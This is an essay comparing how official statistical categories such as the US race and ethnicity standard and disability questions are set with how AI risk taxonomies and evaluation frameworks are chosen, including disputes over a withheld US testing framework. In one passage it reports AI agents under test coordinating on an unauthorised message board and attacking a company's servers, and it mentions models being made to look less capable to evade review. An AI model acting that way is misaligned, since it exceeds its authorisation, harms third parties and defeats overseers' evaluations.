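# Who Defines AI Evaluation Categories: Lessons from Revisions of Official Statistical Standards

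## What a category standard is and who sets one

A category standard is a written rule that fixes which categories people must use when they count, test or report something. Governments keep many such standards, including one for the causes of death that doctors record and another for the races and ethnic groups in a country's official figures. Every revision moves some people from one category to another, and some revisions have set off years of lobbying, research and street protest. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to write lists of the kinds of harm that an AI system might cause. Harms on a list are more likely to be tested for and reported than harms left off it.

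Statisticians have set and revised category standards several times, mostly in public, and their record is a useful comparison for the much shorter one in AI. Most of the history here comes from the American standard for race and ethnicity, now in its third version.

### Categories, measurements, cut-offs and benchmarks

One small audit contains both a category and the things people often confuse with it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) follows a single risk, the leaking of personal data, to a grade for one language model, a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The category is leaked personal data, a named kind of harm that the auditors, who work for the firm Eticas, have committed to look for.

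A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so every model takes the same test. One task in the public benchmark DecodingTrust puts a person's email address in the text given to the model and checks whether the model later reveals it. The measurement is the share of trials in which the model reveals the address, which was 0% when the model had seen no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Together the trials make up a small evaluation, meaning a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

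To turn those percentages into a verdict, the auditors needed a cut-off, the point on a scale at which a case starts to count as belonging to a category. Eticas starts its worst severity band at 60% for this kind of leak, so the model's 84% result earned it the bottom grade, an E. For personal data that a model has memorised in training, the worst band starts at 30%, because the user does not know that the data are involved. Under that cut-off, a result of 51% would also have fallen in the worst band. The firm calls these bands a first-pass calibration, and they reflect a judgement about seriousness that no benchmark could have supplied. AI companies make the same sort of judgement in their safety policies, where they usually call a cut-off a capability threshold.

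The category comes first in this chain. If the taxonomy had contained no entry for leaked personal data, nobody would have picked the benchmark, and there would be no percentage. A category can also exist without a test. Eticas lists a third route for such leaks, from one customer's session into another's, but has no test for it yet.

### The American standard for race and ethnicity

Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15) comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets US federal statistical standards. Its core is a set of minimum categories that every agency bound by the standard must be able to report. The current text (OMB, 2024) lists seven: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which is the newest.

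The rules even cover the wording of the form. An agency must ask a single question and let people tick as many boxes as they like. It may not suggest that some boxes are races and others ethnicities, and it may not offer a "prefer not to respond" box, although answering is nearly always voluntary. Agencies must normally also collect data on more detailed groups, such as Haitian or Vietnamese, and each of these must fit within one of the seven categories. An agency that wants to skip the detail has to ask OMB for an exemption. The standard covers far more than the census. According to the Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET*, the same rules apply to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and to Department of Education forms that local school districts administer.

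OMB describes the categories in SPD 15 as sociopolitical constructs, says they have no biological meaning, and does not allow them to be used to decide who qualifies for a federal programme. SPD 15 governs how agencies ask about race but does not require them to ask. In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Omitting them might well violate other laws, but it would not violate SPD 15.

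The standard has had three versions. OMB's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) set out four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, White) and separately divided people into those of Hispanic origin and everyone else. White included anyone with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East, and people of mixed origins were assigned the single category that best matched how their community saw them. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split the Asian or Pacific Islander category in two, which made five races, and let people report more than one. The 2024 version, which followed a review begun in 2022, combined race and Hispanic origin into one question and moved Middle Eastern and North African people from White into their own category. The Data Foundation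 credits the 1977 version with making self-identification the norm, but that is hard to reconcile with its rule about community recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces the stated preference for self-identification to 1997.

The newest version, from 2024, is in force, but agencies have not all switched to it, so forms based on the 1997 and 2024 versions are both in circulation. OMB (2025) confirmed that the 2024 provisions stand but moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave the large agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried the first public confirmation that administration officials were considering not using the 2024 categories at all.

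### Why people fight over boxes

Civil rights law led to SPD 15. OMB explained in 1997 that the government had acquired new duties to enforce such laws and needed data to monitor equal access to housing, education and employment. This kind of enforcement depends on comparing rates between groups. An official who suspects that mortgage lenders turn away one group needs the number of applications and refusals for that group and for everyone else. The census supplies the denominator for many such rates.

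Suppose that in 1990 a lender had refused Lebanese American applicants twice as often as other applicants. A form with only the minimum categories would have counted them as White, so the federal data collected to detect such discrimination would have shown only a slightly higher refusal rate for White applicants.

Money and political power also depend on the census count, though their link to race categories is looser than rhetoric sometimes implies. NPR ties the distribution of federal funds to the census's population totals. The race data matter more for redrawing voting districts and for enforcing the Voting Rights Act and other anti-discrimination laws. Civil rights advocates feared for these uses when the 2030 proposal came out.

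People also need to be able to find themselves on the form. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified under "Some Other Race" alone. OMB treated the rise in such answers as one of the main signs that its options no longer matched how people identify. A measurement can reveal this kind of fault in its categories only if the form leaves some room for answers that don't fit.

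Sociologists had been writing about this for decades. "Social Categories and Claims in the Liberal State" is a 1992 article by Paul Starr, who lists it next to an essay on the sociology of official statistics in *Work in Social and Political Theory*. The title's pairing of categories with claims fits SPD 15, since a group that wants a remedy from the state usually has to be counted in the state's statistics first.

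The fullest treatment of the wider subject is Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which argues that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. Bowker and Star think this is unavoidable, but they call it an ethical choice and therefore "not bad, but dangerous". They observe that people seldom notice the choice being made, because a classification that works smoothly disappears into forms and procedures. One of their examples is the American immigration rules that ranked some races and classes of people as desirable residents and turned the ranking into quotas.

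Their claim that classifications always bring advantage or suffering is too sweeping to test, but the 1997 revision of SPD 15, which they discuss, supports it. People who identified as multiracial wanted recognition, and they marched on Washington with their families for the right to tick more than one box. Many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed them because they feared that distinctions on which policy depended would be lost from the figures.

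Bowker and Star also relay an observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the terms of their profession's diagnostic manual to talk to one another and to their accounting departments, but often don't believe in the categories. A category standard can evidently stay in use for years through compliance alone. Such a standard lacks legitimacy, which gives people a good reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it.

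### The lists that AI evaluators use

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm an AI system might cause, which people use to decide what to test and report. Many exist, and Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to gather them into one database. They started with 43 documents and had reached 65 by March 2025, with 1,612 separate risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine more frameworks that December, bringing the total to 74. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) repeat that figure in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, along with a total of 1,725 risks.

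The frameworks overlap less than one might expect. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks they found into 24 subdomains and checked which of these each document covered. The average document covered 8, and the broadest covered 19. Of the documents, 56% dealt with AI systems that fail to work reliably, 5% with risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% with the welfare of AI systems themselves. These percentages show how often the documents discuss each risk, not how likely or serious it is.

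Four kinds of list come up most often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. The MIT team built its own taxonomy based on the ones it had collected. Large AI companies write safety policies listing the dangers that the companies promise to track. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which was published in July 2025 and which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

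| List | What it names | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | Twelve risks: information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident falsehoods); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration (over-reliance, for example); information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; value chain and component integration | Nobody: the guidance is voluntary |
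| MIT AI Risk Repository | Seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; AI system safety, failures and limitations | Nobody: it is a research catalogue |
| Company safety policies | A few severe dangers. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement; Google DeepMind's of September 2025 also covered harmful manipulation | The company, by its own promise |
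| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Four systemic risks that a company must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies that sign it and offer the most advanced models |

The first two rows are not category standards under the definition at the start of this section, because no one has to use them. The mandatory lists are the shorter ones, and they focus heavily on catastrophic risks. The voluntary lists consistently include bias, privacy and misinformation. The AI Act itself is one exception to this pattern, since it is binding law and covers a broad range of high-risk uses, such as those in its third annex. But it categorises systems by their purpose rather than by the harms they might cause.

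Even a catalogue without legal force can shape what people see. In April 2026, the MIT researchers and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University matched more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies to find out which risks the world's AI rules cover (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). Such a map cannot show that the rules miss a risk if the taxonomies have no entry for it.

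### One leak under two taxonomies

In an invented but ordinary incident, an online shop's customer-service chatbot, which runs on a large language model, gives a customer another customer's email address. The model repeated the address from the text it was working from, and nobody had attacked it.

The MIT repository's domain taxonomy puts the leak under privacy and security, in the subdomain for AI systems that leak or infer sensitive information. Of the documents collected in the repository, 59% mention this subdomain. A second MIT taxonomy, which sorts risks by cause, would record that an AI system caused the leak unintentionally, after deployment. A regulator who tallied incidents this way would have a row for privacy leaks and could track their number over time.

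The same incident fits none of the four risks that the EU code names. The leak has nothing to do with weapons, it isn't a cyberattack by an AI system, no one has lost control of anything, and no one has manipulated the customer. The code also requires the company to look for further systemic risks, so the company could add one that covers the leak, but a single email address is far from systemic. A table of incidents sorted by the four risks would therefore leave out this leak and a thousand others like it. The code's drafters were concerned with very large-scale harms, and European data protection law deals with leaked addresses separately. Still, anyone who took that table for a full account of how AI goes wrong would conclude that it never gives away personal data.

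Small differences in the facts change how the incident is classified. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their own entry for leaked personal data with seven outside frameworks. It matched the MIT subdomain exactly and NIST's data privacy risk closely, but it matched the AI Act only narrowly, because the nearest provision there concerns attacks on confidentiality. That provision would not cover the chatbot's accidental leak. It would apply if the customer had tricked the chatbot into revealing the address, and an investigator using MIT's causal scheme might well then record an intentional act by a human instead of an accidental one by an AI system.

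Databases of past AI incidents classify them in other ways. Golpayegani and colleagues describe one scheme that records the system's goal, the technology inside it and the technical cause of the failure. That scheme would group the leak with other language-model failures that had the same cause, whatever harm they did. This would help an engineer looking for a recurring fault, but a privacy regulator would have to find the relevant cases one by one. CSET's scheme separates tangible harm from intangible harm, and harm that happened from harm that reasonably could have. An annotator's reading of those terms would determine whether a leaked address that nobody misused counts as harm at all.

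### Who decides, and what the job involves

Bowker and Star ask of categories in general, "Who makes them, and who may change them?" For race and ethnicity in American federal data, a working group of career officials evaluates the standard, agencies do further research, and the public comments. OMB then makes the final decision, as the Congressional Research Service notes. OMB can depart from the advice it receives. In 1997 it accepted its committee's recommendations with two changes, one of which created the separate category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

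AI evaluation has no such office. Each of the 74 frameworks had its own authors, who answered to a university, a company, a standards body or a government. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST (formerly CAISI), tests models against criteria that the government has kept secret. Eticas publishes its categories for anyone to reuse but keeps most of its severity bands private, as the part of its method that it sells. The public therefore mostly cannot see how bad a result has to be before the firm counts it.

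Anyone who sets a category standard faces much the same tasks. The setter needs authority, from a statute or another source, and enough legitimacy that people who lose out will accept the standard. It has to set the cut-offs and consult both the people the categories describe and those who will use the data, who often want different things. Before adopting a draft, it should test for validity, the degree to which a category measures what it is intended to measure. When it revises a standard, it also has to consider backward comparability, the ability to compare new figures with old ones. Statisticians protect this by bridging, or converting figures between the two sets of categories, usually after classifying the same cases both ways. The setter also has to resist capture, the steering of a standard towards the interests of those in power or those being measured, against its stated purpose.

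Much of this was already written down in the 1990s. The committee behind the 1997 revision adopted thirteen principles, which OMB published with its decision. They include sound research before any change, a crosswalk between old and new categories, and attention to cost and to the dignity of respondents, but none of them deals with capture.

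## Deciding who may set the categories

People who think a category standard is mistaken can still have a good reason to accept it. The organisations that opposed letting people tick more than one race box lost the argument in 1997, but they had put their case to OMB, which had the legal power to decide and published its reasons. A company that objects to the way the US government tests AI models in 2026 may not be able to read the rules. Even if both decisions are lawful and right, the first gives its opponents a reason to accept it that the second may not.

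### Legitimacy and its neighbours

A decision is legal if the law gave someone the power to make it. This is a weak standard, since parliaments have enacted some terrible classifications, and the people harmed by them had no good reason to accept them.

Public acceptance is a fact about what people believe or put up with. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy in this sense, as people's belief that those who govern them are entitled to do so. A survey can measure this belief but can't show whether it is justified. People also put up with rules out of habit, or because they have never heard of them. Few Americans could name the office responsible for the race question on their census form, so their answers are weak evidence that they endorse that office.

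A category's accuracy does not settle whether others have reason to use it. Suppose a company privately worked out exactly how good at hacking a model must be before it becomes dangerous. Outsiders couldn't tell that company apart from one that had guessed, so they would have no reason to defer to it. By 2020 the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin fitted millions of people badly. Agencies still had a good reason to keep using them until OMB changed the standard, because figures that each agency had corrected on its own would not have been consistent with one another.

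The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A hospital, a school district and a mortgage regulator that want comparable figures do better with one list than with three, even if each could have written a slightly better one. This is a strong argument for having one body set the categories, but it does little to settle which body, because almost any common list would bring the same benefit.

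### Four grounds for authority

People usually justify a body's authority to set categories by appealing to law, expertise, participation or good results. Most bodies rely on a mixture of these grounds, but each is sometimes used almost alone.

The racial categories in South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 rested only on legal authority. Officials assigned every resident to a race by appearance and general reputation, a method with no scientific support. Most of the people they classified could not vote for the parliament that passed the act, and the classifications helped decide where people could live and whom they could marry.

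The MIT AI Risk Repository's authority comes from its researchers' expertise. No legislature asked them to compile it, and the public had no say in its seven domains. There is also little evidence yet on whether using it helps evaluators catch more harm. Sceptics can check the researchers' work and then ignore it, which is acceptable for a catalogue but would not be for a binding standard.

In the 2001 census of England and Wales, about 390,000 people gave their religion as Jedi after an email campaign wrongly told them that enough answers would make it official. The number of responses was the only argument for a Jedi category, and the statisticians counted these people under "no religion". Many of them were presumably joking, and creating a category based on numbers alone would have made the data on belief worse.

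An organization's categories can be worth using even if it has no official authority to set them. In 2015, *Washington Post* reporters began counting people shot dead by on-duty police officers, using their own definition. They had no legal mandate or statistical agency behind them and held no public consultation, yet they found more than twice as many deaths a year as the FBI had been recording. Anyone who wanted to know how often the police kill people therefore had good reason to use the newspaper's figures.

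The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the appeal to participation "input" legitimacy and the appeal to results "output" legitimacy. Results are an awkward way to justify a category standard, because the categories partly determine which results anyone sees. If a list has no entry for leaked email addresses, those leaks won't be counted and the record will look reassuring. Readers could check the *Post* because a death leaves other traces, such as local news reports. Many AI harms leave no such traces, so a body that sets AI categories has a weaker claim to legitimacy when it cites its own record.

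### The chain behind SPD 15

The American standard for race and ethnicity draws on all four grounds, though not equally. Its main legal basis is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995. The Act makes the director of OMB responsible for government-wide statistical standards, expressly including the classification of data. It also lets OMB enforce them. An agency generally needs OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people, so OMB would usually review an agency's own list of races before the public saw it. People who ignore a form without a valid OMB control number face no penalty.

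Congress delegated most decisions about the categories but made some itself. In 1976, a year before the first version of SPD 15, it passed a resolution that called for federal data on Americans of Spanish origin. Since the 2000s it has used spending laws to make the Census Bureau keep "Some Other Race" on its forms.

Within OMB, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs oversees statistical policy, and the chief statistician heads the unit that does the work. The Act requires the chief statistician to be a trained and experienced professional statistician, and other rules protect the independence of statistical agencies. The interagency group that began work on the latest recommendations in September 2022 consisted of career staff from the 13 principal statistical agencies, 24 large departments and agencies, and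 one other agency that relies on the data.

The group only makes recommendations, and OMB decides whether to adopt them. OMB can evidently also choose not to act. It put an earlier group's proposals out for public comment in March 2017, but no revision followed, and five years passed before a new group took up the question. The main limit on OMB is publicity. It publishes both the recommendations and its decision, so anyone can see where officials overruled the specialists, as they did over the separate Pacific Islander category in 1997.

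### Who writes the lists in AI

An AI company has authority over its own risk list because it owns the model. Its staff usually know more about the model than anyone else does, but they can also change the list without outside approval. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its safety policy and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The law defines the catastrophic risks that a framework must address but lets each company set its own thresholds for them.

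Industry consortia let more organizations take part in the decision. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, chose twelve hazard categories for AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024. The categories range from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. The consortium has expertise and allows some participation, but some of its members build the models being tested. No law requires developers to use the benchmark.

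Of the bodies described here, the European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal basis and comes closest to OMB's position. Elected legislators and national governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office facilitates codes of practice that explain how. A company that declines to sign the current code must show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

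The American testing centre works mainly through agreements with developers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate early versions of their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Its parent agency, NIST, has the technical reputation that such work needs. In July, NIST opened a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But another agency decides which models count as dangerous enough for special treatment, and that is the most consequential American decision.

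Governments also cooperate through a network of AI institutes, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would use the network to advocate for US interests, and that the early consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts.

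The network published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on 24 July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The page lists the audience as outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance asks evaluators first to state why the test is needed, then to define exactly what it should measure, and then to justify the claim that the chosen tasks measure it. They must also say what the definition leaves out.

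The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not tell evaluators which dangers to test for. Its guidance covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents, of a model's tendencies and of how much a model helps a human user, as well as how to interpret results. Ten governments could agree on this much because they had left out the contested part. The network acknowledges that the choice of method still affects the choice of category, because evaluators who decide to automate grading tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on the network's Seoul meeting.

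### The testing rules that the White House has withheld

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a secret benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting several other officials. The director of NIST is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed among the officials whom the NSA must consult on each decision.

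The other is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any release to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

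Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended two of its most advanced models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), officials had never before used that legal authority to control access to an AI model. They lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode made it harder to accept the word "voluntary", because a company that remembers it may well hesitate to decline an invitation to cooperate.

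The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework and would not publish it. An unnamed official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Press accounts collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describe part of the framework. They describe a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but leave both halves of that definition vague. Openly released models fall outside the framework.

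Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates over executive power, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. It sued on 1 September. Eight days later a coalition letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), urged the president to release the framework. The first response came quickly, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described it as 132 pages so heavily blacked out that they disclosed little beyond the names of two officials in the discussion.

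The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, answered that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the accompanying index. It lists 30 records, 60 pages in all:

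- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, that identify trusted partners

The government relies partly on the exemption for national security secrets for the framework itself. That exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Either the official was wrong or someone has classified at least part of the text since then. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

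Protect Democracy has not asked for the threshold itself, so even a complete win would leave it secret. The group wants to know who decides, by what steps and under which law. Anyone can already read roughly the same information about SPD 15.

### Secrecy and publication

The argument for secrecy is that a hostile state could exploit what a test reveals. A benchmark of hacking skill, for example, shows which attacks the government worries about and, by omission, which it has not thought of. This argument is convincing for the test questions and probably for the threshold, but less so for a description of who reviews a model and for how long.

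The next premise is that secrecy prevents gaming. The White House has already shown the American framework to several developers, the people with a motive to game the test, and hiding it from everyone else does nothing to stop them. The danger of gaming is real, because developers who know what is in a test can prepare for it, and the score then stops measuring what it should. The institutes' network recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private because models trained on them can score too high. In the American test, a developer who wanted to avoid a 30-day review would try to make the model look less capable than it is.

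The government also has to protect what companies tell it in confidence, and it says it drew its list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. If the list were public, attackers would know which organisations have early copies of, or early access to, a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. That seems a good reason to black out the names, but not the criteria for choosing them.

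The argument for withholding everything also requires that no part of the records be safe to release, which the government asserts of all 60 pages. Others in the field separate what they can share from what they should withhold. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI institute says evaluators should share enough for others to understand and trust their results. As AISI summarises its position, evaluators should be open about aims and methods but hold back dangerous data and details of successful attacks. MLCommons publishes its hazard definitions but keeps the prompts for its official grades private. An outsider can't rule out that the seven-page framework quotes secret thresholds in every paragraph, but the Freedom of Information Act allows a judge to read it in private and find out.

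On the other side, Protect Democracy first argues from accountability that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. That argument alone supports only confidential disclosure to legislators and judges, so the case for general publication depends on who else needs the rules. Protect Democracy names companies left out of the early-access programme, open-source developers with no visible way in, investors, and state legislators writing their own AI laws. It also fears favouritism. Its case page, Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies before. The accusation comes from a party to the lawsuit, but even if it is wrong, secret selection criteria would make favouritism hard to detect.

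Independent evaluators have a more practical need to know what the government already tests. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Evaluators now designing tests for this kind of failure don't know whether the government already has such a test. An account of a past incident is safer to publish than a test that officials intend to reuse, so the comparison supports publishing the framework's scope but not its questions.

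Publication would also let outsiders catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check on either step. One possible mistake is already visible because the order is public. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would apparently miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The press accounts suggest a wider definition. Nobody outside the process can tell which definition the government applies, though this is among the most basic facts about a category standard.

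Much of this disagreement would disappear if the two sides argued about particular pages. The case for secrecy is stronger for test questions, thresholds and partners' names, while the case for publication is stronger for scope, procedure and legal basis. Official statisticians have long made a similar distinction, publishing the categories and the rules for using them but keeping individual people's answers confidential.

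### The accord, a clearinghouse and three bills

The White House's next step leaves most of the decisions with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord in September 2026, and in early December they agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, officially the "Super Intelligence Force". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

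The accord names one kind of danger that the controls should prevent, which is models getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Beyond that, "standards" seems to mean rules that each company adopts for itself. The reported terms don't require the six companies to use the same categories, so six auditors could report in February on six different lists. The pledges are also voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date for the auditors to finish.

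The companies will choose and pay those auditors. To address this problem, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Those companies could no longer shop for a lenient firm, and auditors would not need to please a client to win the next contract.

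Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this design partly because, they argue, two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence that a federal agency can bring to a dispute. They therefore want Congress to have agencies supervise private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. The plan deals well with who does the checking but offers less on who writes the list of harms to check for, which even an accredited and neutrally assigned auditor needs. And because the scheme is opt-in, the companies with the most to hide could stay out. A separate proposal from the same organisation, by Mingyan Liu, would have federally funded research centres assess the NSA's benchmark and NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but notes that the centres already have secure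 facilities and don't depend on developers' fees.

Only legislation could give an American body the kind of authority that OMB has over SPD 15. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would make the choice of what to test for much more consequential. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

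All three would move the decision from the NSA's secret process to a civilian department that answers to Congress under a statute. The final wording would determine whether the new regulator had to publish its categories and consult anyone before changing them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

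## Deciding where a category begins

A body with the authority to name a category must also decide how much of something is enough to count. Hearing fades gradually, for example, and an AI model can give a would-be attacker a little help or a lot. Statisticians can calculate how many cases fall on each side of a proposed cut-off, and how often a case would switch sides if measured again. They can't determine from those calculations whether it is worse to leave people out or to include too many. The US Census Bureau ran into this problem when it tried to change how it counts disabled people.

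### Six questions and the word "serious"

Since 2008 the American Community Survey, the Bureau's largest household survey, has asked six yes-or-no questions about disability. They ask whether a person has:

- deafness or serious difficulty hearing
- blindness or serious difficulty seeing, even with glasses
- serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, because of a physical, mental or emotional condition
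- serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs
- difficulty dressing or bathing
- difficulty doing errands alone, because of such a condition

A person who answers "yes" to any of the six questions counts as disabled. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services recommended the same questions for all its surveys, so they serve as a standard well beyond the survey they came from.

These questions replaced an older set that, according to the Census Bureau's *How Disability Data are Collected from The American Community Survey*, focused on whether people had particular conditions rather than how those conditions affected their lives. The Bureau's *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023) traces the present version to a committee of federal agencies. The committee wanted figures to monitor whether disabled people could take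 a full part in society, as the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 intends, and to estimate how many people were eligible for services. Some members wanted answers on a scale, but the paper form had no room for one, so the committee settled for yes or no and put "serious" into several questions to keep out milder cases.

That left each respondent to decide what counted as "serious." In 43 interviews in 2019 and 2020, researchers at the U.S. National Center for Health Statistics found that people with similar minor difficulties gave different answers, and that those who answered "yes" varied widely in ability.

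The same agency already had an alternative in the short set of questions from the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, whose secretariat it hosts. The United Nations Statistical Commission set up this group of national statisticians after a seminar in 2001. The questions cover seeing, hearing, walking, remembering or concentrating, self-care and communicating. People answer each one with "no difficulty", "some difficulty", "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all". If a country needs a single disability rate, the group recommends counting as disabled anyone who gives either of the last two answers to at least one question. The Census Bureau planned to adopt the questions with this cut-off and keep its own question about errands as a seventh.

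### One set of answers, two disability rates

In late 2022 the Census Bureau tested the new questions on a national sample of about 120,000 addresses, which excluded Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. It divided the addresses into three groups. One group got the existing disability questions and another got the new ones. *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions* (Young, 2023) reports the results by age and type of difficulty.

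| Share of people counted as disabled | Six yes-or-no questions | New questions, "a lot of difficulty" or worse | New questions, "some difficulty" or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13.9% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 8.7% | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| Aged 65 and over | 31.2% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Difficulty hearing | 4.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Difficulty seeing | 2.6% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
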